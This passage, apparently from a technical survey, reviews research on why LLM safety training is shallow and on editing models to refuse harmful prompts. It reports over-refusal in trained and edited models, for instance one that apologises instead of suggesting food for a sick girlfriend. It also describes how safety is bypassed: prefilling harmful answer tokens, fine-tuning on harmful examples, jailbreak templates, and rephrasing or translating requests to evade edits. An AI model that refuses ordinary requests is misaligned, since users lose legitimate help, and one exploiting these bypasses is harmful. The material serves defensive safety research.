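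D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w, with P taken from the safety-trained model and Q from the base model. Suppose there were only two possible first tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero.

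The researchers paired each of their 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked. They gave the instruction and the first part of the answer to the base and safety-trained versions of a model, compared their predictions for the next token, and repeated this at each position in the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

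When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model still produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, not far below the base model's 68.6% with no tokens supplied.

The early tokens also matter when someone tries to undo the safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The researchers also tried adding a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for later ones. With this penalty, the same examples raised the rate to 4.6%. This suggests that this model's safety depends more on the first few tokens than on the rest of the answer.

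These measurements concern the model's outputs, but its internal state may still indicate that an answer is harmful long after the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted in the middle of an answer, the internal state at that marker clearly separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The separation improves as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary tokens around the marker. So a model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal state contains information that the answer is harmful.

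### Why later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data are partly responsible. Human writers produce examples that refuse from the first word, since it would be strange to write half a set of dangerous instructions and then apologise. When a model trains on scores for its own answers, it soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal, so training rarely penalises it for continuing an answer that started harmfully.

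Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the base model's confidence once a refusal has begun. During training, how much each token changes the weights depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. For the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the derivative with respect to that token's score is p − 1. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later token 0.99, the derivative has a size of 0.95 for the first and only 0.01 for the later one.

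In their proof, they assume that beyond some position t_c, the base model gives each next token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. The derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to the scores then have a total squared size below 2ε, so the late tokens barely affect the weights. The same applies to DPO, including the part that lowers the probability of the harmful answer, because the base model also continues harmful answers confidently. By induction, the argument holds at every training step, so the trained model stays close to the base model at every late position.

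However, real models assign lower probabilities than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. These probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary language, where many words could fit, and Lyu and colleagues present it as evidence for a softer version of the assumption. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is 1. These derivatives can never reach 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. In the simple calculation above, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.5 only roughly halves the derivative.

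The theorem also caps the learning rate, and the cap falls as the number of training steps rises, which in effect limits how much the weights can change in total. It therefore describes fairly gentle training, and longer or more aggressive training could affect later tokens. The explanation is plausible as a tendency, but it probably doesn't account for all of the concentration at the start.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives another reason, which applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model produces whole answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Young proves that the learning signal at each position equals the covariance between how harmful the answer is expected to be after the next token and the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. Once an answer's harmfulness is settled, later tokens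 can't change it, so the covariance at their positions is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Young's account doesn't depend on the model being confident. If a judge would count an answer as harmful after its second sentence, whatever comes next, then stopping in the third doesn't improve the model's score, even if the model is quite unsure how to continue. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model, but they need different remedies. Training on unexpected transitions would help with the mechanism Lyu and colleagues describe, while Young's would require a score that rewards a model for stopping late.

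### Training the later tokens as well

Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model to refuse after a harmful answer has already begun. They call these training texts safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and training minimises

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

In half the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting texts break off mid-sentence and refuse, so they rarely occur in normal training data. The researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 256 of the texts. To keep the model as useful as before, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

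The divergence from the base model rose at later positions. When the researchers supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases instead of 57.0%. Attacks that search for an adversarial addition to the prompt succeeded 18.4% of the time instead of 36.5% on the same instructions. The model remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

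A model that has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer may still encode the rest of it. One such model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although in several cases its rate of harmful answers rose less than the original model's.

Other kinds of training, such as the reordered DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also change later parts of the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. It reports that on harmful prompts the trained models diverge strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts they diverge little.

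*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the change near the start of the answer. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which determines the rest of the answer. The model's predictions differ from those of a version without this training throughout the assessment, and differ most around the decision. After that the difference gradually disappears, so the protection depends on the model making the right decision.

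A small divergence late in an answer doesn't prove that training was superficial everywhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not establish that further training of a base model affects only style, or that it always leaves reasoning circuits unchanged.

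### Do some training methods work better?

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compares three alternatives to DPO for training a model to refuse, using the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Its reasoning version adds a chain of reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful. The third method, ORPO, trains the model on preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but needs no frozen reference model.

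They tested the models on two sets of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, and on 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Training | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | none (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
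| | supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | none (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | none (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

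ORPO cut harmful answers the most overall, but it made every model refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. In Llama, supervised fine-tuning did worse than ORPO on both measures. It hardly reduced harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts, yet it made the model refuse 59.6% of the harmless prompts. This is probably because the model had learned to react to words that look dangerous, which harmless prompts can contain and disguised harmful prompts can avoid.

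Some of ORPO's tendency to refuse may come from its different training data rather than the method. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 examples for it from the safety data.

They also studied how each method produces refusals, by replacing one component's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless prompt. They measured how this changed the gap between two scores, that of the most likely refusing token minus that of the most likely complying token. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the gap became what it is for the harmless prompt. If the gap is 4 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 2 after the replacement, the effect is 0.25. A negative effect means that the component had been working against refusal.

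The training method affects how a model comes to refuse. In Llama, the most influential component after supervised fine-tuning was a single attention head that worked against refusal (effect −0.33). After training with reasoning, it was one feed-forward layer (effect 0.90), and after ORPO, the influence was spread over several feed-forward layers. In Gemma, both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over all the components tested. In all three models, the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one after training with reasoning.

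Nguyen and colleagues argue that good safety training should have three properties: refusal should not depend on a few components, steering the model towards safety should not damage its other abilities, and small local changes should be enough to correct its safety behaviour. They conclude that none of the methods achieved all three.

The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. Llama failed the test of separate abilities under every method. When the researchers added more and more of the refusal direction to its internal state, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4%. Gemma's accuracy stayed nearly constant under the same treatment, even after ORPO. The paper still counts ORPO in Gemma as failing this test because the model refuses so many harmless prompts, which is a fault but isn't part of the test's definition. The main objection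 to training with reasoning is that writing out the reasoning takes extra compute, which isn't covered by the three properties either.

The evidence that local correction fails is stronger. Changing the output of a single attention head barely reduced harmful answers in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, probably because other components compensated. After ORPO, the same kind of change made Gemma refuse more harmless prompts, and in Llama a strong enough change made the model repeat itself. The researchers did not try this in Qwen, where individual heads had little influence on refusal. These changes all act on activations while the model runs, so a lasting change to the weights might have different effects.

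## Can one example teach a model to answer harmful prompts safely?

One example can be enough to make a model refuse a wide range of harmful prompts, including many that look nothing like it. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this by making a lasting change to one weight matrix in one layer, using one harmful prompt and one safe answer. Lee and colleagues had found that DPO leaves toxic value vectors almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues wanted to erase the source of harmful answers instead of bypassing it.

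The edited models behaved very differently, but the evidence of erasure is weak. In later tests, many of the "safe" answers this kind of edit produces were just repeated words.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

To test their edits, the researchers built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories: offensive language, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy, pornography and politics. The researchers also collected 48 attack templates, texts designed to get a model to answer whatever question someone inserts. Of these, 38 set up a pretence, such as a fictional scene or a research experiment.

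Each combination of a question and a template comes with a safe and an unsafe answer. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers, with instructions to apologise and then explain the refusal. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe ones. The test set combines 90 questions with 15 templates to make 1,350 prompts. A small classifier, trained on hand-labelled answers, labels each model output as safe or unsafe, with about 97% accuracy on held-out examples.

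The researchers edit the original model with one test prompt, measure the result, and restore the original model before the next edit. Defence success is the share of edited prompts that now get a safe answer. The researchers measure defence generalisation separately on four kinds of prompt that the edit did not use: the harmful question without a template, the same question in a new template, a new question in the same template, and a new question in a new template.

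### How the edit works

Wang and colleagues call their method Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. It first chooses a layer. The model processes the safe and the unsafe answer to the same prompt, and DINM compares the internal states h after each layer ℓ:

d_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

The bars stand for straight-line distance. If the distances in a three-layer model were 2, 5 and 9, DINM would edit the third layer.

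The researchers call the chosen layer the toxic layer and its matrix of value vectors the toxic region, but the distance does not measure toxicity specifically, because an apology and a list of instructions also differ in tone, vocabulary and what is likely to come next. The distance also depends on depth, because the numbers in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. An online research post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, gives an average growth of about 4.5% per layer in one case. At that rate, a difference of the same relative size would be about four times as large after layer 32 as after layer 1.

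In Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, DINM chose the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, it chose layer 29 for 1,147 prompts, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. The choice seems to depend more on the model than on the prompt.

DINM then trains the value matrix of that layer and freezes all other weights. Let X be the harmful prompt, Y the safe answer and q an ordinary request. S is a short instruction that the researchers add to the end of every prompt, asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. The two losses are

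L_edit = −log P_new(Y | X, S)

L_keep = D(P_new(· | q, S) ‖ P_old(· | q, S))

and the total is

L = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep

The first loss, L_edit, falls as the safe answer becomes more probable. The second penalises side effects by measuring the KL divergence between the edited and the original model's predictions for the ordinary request. This penalty starts at its minimum of zero because the two models are identical, so the first of DINM's ten steps depends only on L_edit. The penalty affects later steps, once the model has changed.

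The unsafe answer helps determine the layer, but it appears in neither loss, so training doesn't lower its probability directly. It becomes less likely because training raises the probability of the safe answer, and the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one.

### How far one edit generalises

The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after editing.

| Test prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | after | Mistral-7B-v0.1, before | after |
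|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The edited prompt | 44.44 | 96.02 | 41.33 | 95.41 |
| Question without a template | 84.30 | 95.58 | 50.00 | 99.19 |
| Same question, new template | 22.00 | 77.28 | 47.22 | 95.00 |
| New question, same template | 46.59 | 96.55 | 43.26 | 99.56 |
| New question, new template | 21.15 | 77.54 | 48.70 | 93.59 |
| Average without the edited prompt | 43.51 | 86.74 | 47.30 | 96.84 |

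The effect also carried over between categories. After an edit with an example from one category, Llama gave safe answers to at least 73% of prompts from each of the others, and Mistral to at least 95%. The original models had given harmful answers to all these prompts.

FT-L, an older method that also edits a single layer, generalises less well. It fine-tunes a feed-forward layer that earlier research had linked to factual recall. After this edit, Llama answered 97.70% of the edited prompts safely, slightly more than with DINM, but only 38.81% of prompts in which both the question and the template were new.

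On a separate test set, Wang and colleagues compared single-example edits with DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the full training set. Three edits of Mistral, each with a different example, averaged 97.12% safe answers, against 93.70% for DPO and 87.53% for supervised fine-tuning. The choice of example made more difference in Llama, where the three edits scored between 84.32% and 92.84%.

### How much of this comes from the edit?

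The main figures compare an original model without the added instruction S to an edited model with S. Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. The averages below cover the same four kinds of new prompt.

| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Instruction only | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Edit only | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| Instruction, edit in a random layer | 76.0 | 67.2 |
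| Instruction and edit, no penalty | 88.4 | 96.8 |
| Full method | 86.7 | 96.8 |

The instruction alone produces about half of the total improvement in both models. When both the question and the template were new, it led to more safe answers than the edit alone (55.33% against 52.17% in Llama, and 74.81% against 60.60% in Mistral). One reason may be that some templates end with the first words of a compliant answer, and the instruction comes after them, so the model no longer has to continue from those words.

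Without the instruction, the edit generalised much better to new questions than to new templates. Llama answered safely 98.91% of the time when a new question appeared in the template from the edit, but only 63.04% of the time when the question from the edit appeared in a new template. For Mistral, the figures were 95.40% and 63.76%. The edited models had apparently learned to react partly to the template's wording, not just to the harm in the question.

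The choice of layer matters in Mistral, where editing a random layer gave a worse result than adding the instruction without editing. But the "random" layer seems to be layer 1, since its scores are identical to those for layer 1 in an appendix. Editing layer 15 gave 75.7% and editing layer 31 gave 78.1%, still only slightly better than the instruction alone.

This doesn't necessarily mean that toxicity is concentrated in layer 32. The model compares the last layer's output directly with the vocabulary to score possible next words, so no later layer can weaken a change made there. Ten steps at the same learning rate may therefore have a larger effect there than in earlier layers. Tuning the learning rate separately for each layer would help to tell the two explanations apart.

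The penalty for side effects had surprisingly little effect. Removing it left the defence scores almost unchanged, raised Llama's question-answering accuracy from 53.37% to 54.75% and lowered Mistral's from 47.53% to 46.05%. The penalty covers only one ordinary request per edit, which is probably too little to protect the model's other abilities.

### What the edit costs

Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as relatively minor. In Llama, accuracy on factual questions fell from 55.15% to 53.37%, and the news summarisation score fell from 22.29 to 20.22. In Mistral, accuracy fell from 51.24% to 47.53%, and the summarisation score fell from 16.43 to 13.01, or about a fifth. Fluency, a score that drops when a model repeats itself, fell from 6.66 to 5.28 in Llama and from 5.34 to 4.58 in Mistral.

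How much an edit harms question answering depends on the example. Mistral's question-answering scores ranged from 36.56% to 47.53% after three different edits. Some points were lost because the edited models refused to answer. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinion. Training on the full dataset lowered the score far more, to 10.25% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.12% with DPO.

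Factual questions and news articles don't look much like the prompts used in the edit, so they are a mild test of side effects. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, instead tested harmless instructions, such as requests for advice. They scored how similar the model's answers were before and after the edit, with 100 meaning the same, and also measured the answers' fluency.

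| Model | Safe answers to new harmful prompts | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency, before → after | Question answering, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.40% | 3.92 | 7.89 → 1.20 | 64.83 → 62.98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.74% | 13.55 | 7.66 → 3.43 | 55.15 → 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.95% | 66.16 | 7.41 → 6.69 | 59.18 → 59.57 |

The edited Llama-3 model has a nearly perfect defence score and lost under two points in question answering, but it barely answers ordinary requests. When someone asked what food to make for a sick girlfriend, it apologised, refused, and kept apologising. In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also criticise tuning a whole layer as too coarse.

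Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called ToxEdit, which edits a copy of the value matrix and keeps the original. A classifier uses the model's internal state to send only harmful-looking prompts through the edited copy. With ToxEdit, Llama-3 answered 98.55% of new harmful prompts safely, and the similarity on harmless requests rose to 95.36. Without the classifier, every prompt went through the edited copy and similarity fell to 6.71.

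ToxEdit is therefore much more usable than DINM, but by design it only hides harmful answers. The original matrix stays in the model and still processes any harmful prompt that the classifier misses.

### Did the edit erase anything?

Wang and colleagues' evidence for erasure comes from a toxicity probe like the one Lee and colleagues used. They measured the chosen layer's toxicity as the average cosine similarity between the probe and the layer's value vectors. In Mistral, DINM lowered this measure by 2.72% without changing the activations that flow into the value matrix. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO left the measure almost unchanged but greatly changed those activations. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM makes the region itself less toxic.

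The unchanged activations are not evidence for this, because the method guarantees them. The input to the value matrix depends only on the text and the earlier weights, which DINM freezes, so the same text must produce the same activations before and after the edit.

The 2.72% is hard to interpret because it is an average. If all the value vectors had started out equally similar to the probe, removing the toxic part of one vector in 37 would lower the average about as much as weakening that part by 2.7% in every vector. Removing it from some vectors would be a real but partial erasure, while weakening it slightly in all of them would leave nearly all of it in place. The probe may also miss most of what SafeEdit tests, because it was trained to recognise abusive comments, and an answer about selling stolen art or manipulating share prices can be harmful but polite.

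After the same edit, the share of unsafe answers to new prompts fell from 52.7% to 3.2%. A tiny change in the weights can cause a drop this large. Suppose a model starts with a refusal 47% of the time and complies otherwise. Raising the refusal's score by 3.5 relative to the score for complying multiplies the odds of refusing by about 33 and raises the probability to 97%. A last-layer edit only has to move a few word scores by that much. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they matched DPO by adjusting activations by about 1%.

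The small fall in toxicity is compatible with the large change in behaviour, but it fits masking better than removal, because about 97% of the toxicity remains in the matrix by the researchers' own measure. Something other than this fall may have made the answers safer. To find out, one could split the weight change into the part along the probe's direction and the rest, and apply each separately. If the rest alone produced the refusals, the fall in measured toxicity would be a side effect.

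Wang and colleagues did not run this test. They call their account a hypothetical mechanism and write that DINM reduces toxicity only to a certain extent. Some later work repeats the claim more firmly. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts DPO, which may merely suppress toxic parameters, with the permanent adjustments that DINM makes. But DPO also changes the weights permanently, so permanence is not a difference between the two methods.

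A model can score high on SafeEdit without any change to its weights. Several of the same researchers showed this a year later with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised the share of safe answers on SafeEdit from 62.30% to 89.93% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, and from 70.37% to 95.78% in the instruction-trained version. The harmful associations were all still in the weights and would have their old effect once the steering was switched off.

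### Why one refusal can be enough

One example can affect a model's answers to every kind of harmful prompt by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that base models usually continue safely after a refusal, so the edit doesn't have to overwrite the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, which one example could hardly do.

*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) extends this result to diffusion language models, which fill in an answer's tokens over several rounds rather than strictly from left to right. Placing a refusal in the answer at the start of this process made the base versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B much safer. The refusal worked anywhere in the answer, but it worked best at the beginning.

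In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on 100 harmful examples, which raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the model on one refusal, repeated ten times, and the rate fell to zero. The rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen-2.5, in both cases to slightly below the rate before the harmful training.

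Their explanation is that different refusals push the model's weights in much the same direction. An example's gradient gives the direction of that push. They split the gradient of one refusal into separate patterns, ranked by size. The 20 largest accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's total squared size, depending on the model. They then compared the directions of these patterns with those of the average gradient over 256 refusals. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94.

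The wording of the example still matters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, an example refusing a general question about getting around security checks cut harmful answers from 95.2% to zero, while one refusing a question about malware left them at 16.4%.

All these models had been through safety training before the harmful fine-tuning, so the single refusal may have restored behaviour they had already learned. Wang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-v0.1 are better evidence that one example can also work in a base model. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a hundred harmful examples nearly eliminated refusal and a single refusal example brought it back. The harmful training had evidently not removed the ability to refuse, and a single refusal is no more likely to remove the ability to comply.

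### Safe answers that are only nonsense

A model that repeats one word produces no harmful content for a classifier to detect, so its score improves even though it has stopped producing meaningful text. Dong, Tang and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, and in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (February 2026) they examined how much it affects the results of editing. In one of their examples, the answer to a question about hacking a cash machine is the word "Car" repeated.

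In one study, editing six models with DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers on 50 SafeEdit prompts. The study also used a detector for extreme repetition, such as an answer that ends in a loop. After the edits, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

These edits used a learning rate of 0.0005, the value Wang and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For Mistral they list 0.00001, one-fiftieth of that, so Mistral's collapse at the higher rate doesn't show that their own Mistral edits produced nonsense. In their printed examples, the edited Mistral typically starts with a sensible refusal and then repeats one sentence from that refusal until the answer ends.

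Dong and colleagues also varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 1 to 15. In Mistral, high rates removed almost all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, more steps gradually made unsafe answers rarer and the text more repetitive, but safety stopped improving well before the model was safe. The other models showed a similar trade-off, again except for Qwen2-7B.

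The result at low rates is hard to reconcile with the 95.41% success that Wang and colleagues report for Mistral. Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answers' safety, while Wang and colleagues used a different classifier, which may explain part of the gap.

For their remaining experiments, they counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and chose the learning rate and number of steps that gave the fewest failures for each model. The best settings varied widely, from 2 steps at 0.00005 for Mistral to 13 steps at 0.0005 for Qwen2-7B. Even with these settings, the edits worked noticeably less well on a different set of English prompts than they had during tuning.

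If a model collapses into repeating itself, that is poor evidence that its harmful answers have been removed, because it can no longer give any answer, harmful or not.

### Ten edits in a row

Wang and colleagues reset the model after every edit, but a developer who wants to fix several problems would have to keep the earlier edits. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of keeping them, using ten harmful prompts. They edited each model with the first prompt, edited the result with the second, and so on, testing all ten prompts after every edit. If the edits worked together, failures should have become steadily rarer.

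This happened only in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. Ministral-8B did not, but it gave more unsafe answers, apparently because later edits interfered with earlier ones. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used one random set of ten prompts in one order, so it is uncertain exactly how many edits a model can take.

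If all refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction, as Zhang and colleagues' gradients suggest, ten edits in a row may act like one edit that is far too strong, and strong edits cause repetition. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on more refusals made models only a little safer but noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. A shared direction can't explain the result for Ministral-8B, however, where the edits seem to have worked against each other.

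### Nine languages

Translating a harmful prompt changes its wording but not the request, so translation is a good test of how well an edit generalizes. Dong and colleagues translated 100 prompts from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first tested the models in the same language they had used for the edit. DINM worked consistently only in Qwen2-7B. Its effect was much weaker in the other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral-8B less safe.

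They then edited the models in English and tested them in the other languages. Most models gave far fewer safe answers to the translated prompts. In these models, harmful answers that had become rare in English were still available in another language, so the edit had only masked them.

Qwen2-7B was again the exception. Two annotators who speak English and Chinese checked its answers by hand. Before editing, it gave unsafe answers to 88 of the 100 English prompts and 90 of the Chinese ones. After DINM edits in English, 3 of the English answers and 2 of the Chinese ones were unsafe. Editing in Chinese left 3 unsafe Chinese answers, so an English example worked just as well.

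In the same model, FT-M, a simpler method that fine-tunes one layer, left 82 unsafe Chinese answers when the edit was in Chinese but only 41 when it was in English. The language of the example evidently matters, but matching it to the language of the prompt isn't always best.

In Qwen2-7B, DINM produced readable refusals that carried over to another language. This could be because the edit removed the harmful association or because it made the model more likely to refuse in general. Dong and colleagues did not test the edited model on harmless requests, where excessive refusal would show up first.

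## What happens to the old association when a new one is written into the weights?

DINM trains a value matrix in small steps, and the prompts this will affect are hard to predict. They are easier to predict with other editing methods, which calculate the change to the matrix from a formula. The new association replaces the old one only for inputs that resemble the edited one, and researchers have recovered most of the old answers in experiments on edited facts.

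### How to write a fact into a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact a model has learned, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, and the results suggested that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers help recall a fact when they process the last token of the subject's name. ROME edits the value matrix W of one such layer.

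The layer's output is Wk, where the columns of W are the value vectors and k is the list of activations (m₁, …, m_N). Editing papers call k the key and Wk the value, so in this section a key is the whole list of activations at a token, not the key vector of a single unit.

ROME has three steps:

1. Put random words in front of the subject's name, record the activations at its last token, and average them over many such texts. This gives the key k*.
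2. Search for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to the model's general idea of the subject.
3. Change W so that it turns k* into exactly v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step uses a matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, that measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. The edit avoids the heavily used directions.

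MEMIT, the method that Das and colleagues used against toxicity, extends this to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the exact condition and minimise the total squared error over the old and new associations together. The solution is

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK

The columns of K are the new keys and those of V the new values, so R is the difference between the desired and current outputs. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), newer editors such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced the side effects of both methods.

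### Tying a harmful word to a refusal

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses MEMIT's formula to connect harmful words to a refusal. In a factual edit, the key comes from the fact's named subject. Harmful requests often have no named subject, so DELMAN asks GPT-4 to pick out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful. GPT-4 then writes five texts of 15 to 30 words that contain the word, and the key, k*, is the average of the activations at that word.

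The target output v* is the vector v that minimises

−log P_v(refusal | q) + λ × D(P_v(· | "What is X?") ‖ P(· | "What is X?"))

Here q is the harmful request, X is the harmful word, and P_v is the model with v in place of the layer's output at that word. The first term makes the refusal likely, and every request gets the same one-sentence refusal. The second term is a KL divergence that penalises changes to the model's answer when someone only asks what the word means. The weight λ is 0.0625.

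This penalty affects only the choice of v*. When someone asks "What is a bomb?", the word still produces a key similar to k*, so the edited layer adds much the same vector as it does for a harmful request. The search therefore has to find a vector that later layers turn into a refusal for the harmful request and an ordinary definition for the question. The penalty does not cover harmless questions that use the word in other ways.

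DELMAN applies MEMIT's formula to layers 7 and 8. The paper states that the new weights must turn k* into exactly v*, but the formula only makes the output approximately v*.

### A two-dimensional example

For a single edit, the formula simplifies to

W′k = Wk + s(k) × r

where r = v* − Wk* is the intended change and s(k) = k*ᵀ (C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ k is the share of it that reaches a key k.

Suppose a layer has two units, C is 0.1 times the identity matrix, and k* = (1, 0). Then C + k*k*ᵀ is diagonal, with entries 1.1 and 0.1. Its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/1.1 and 10, so s(k) is the first coordinate of k divided by 1.1.

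| Key | Share of the change, MEMIT's formula | Share of the change, ROME's exact condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 91% | 100% |
| (0.3, 0.954), a partly similar key | 27% | 30% |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | 0% | 0% |

The edit reaches only 91% at k* because MEMIT fits the new association by least squares, which is a compromise between that association and the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the difference between MEMIT and ROME, which imposes the new association as an exact condition.

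At (0, 1), the layer's output is exactly what it was before the edit, so a harmful request that produces this key still gets the old output. A request could do this by describing a dangerous object without naming it, or by naming it in another language, although only an experiment can show how far the key moves in such cases.

The example exaggerates how cleanly an edit separates keys. Real keys have thousands of coordinates and overlap, so few would escape the edit completely. In practice, C is not uniform, and DELMAN writes many words into two layers at once. Later layers are nonlinear, so 27% of the intended change might be enough for a refusal or might have no visible effect. The example also leaves out the unedited layers, which can contribute to the old answer even when the edit works perfectly.

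### Recovering the old answer

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, did something similar to the example in real models, changing the keys but not the edited weights. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B with five methods, including MEMIT. They then trained a prefix, a short sequence of input vectors placed before the question, to bring back the original answers. On facts not used to train it, the prefix restored the original model's top answer 80% of the time on average. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens restored it 49% of the time.

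In the models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the edit's contribution to the output of the edited layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama-3. The change to the matrix was still there, but it added much less to the output for the new keys.

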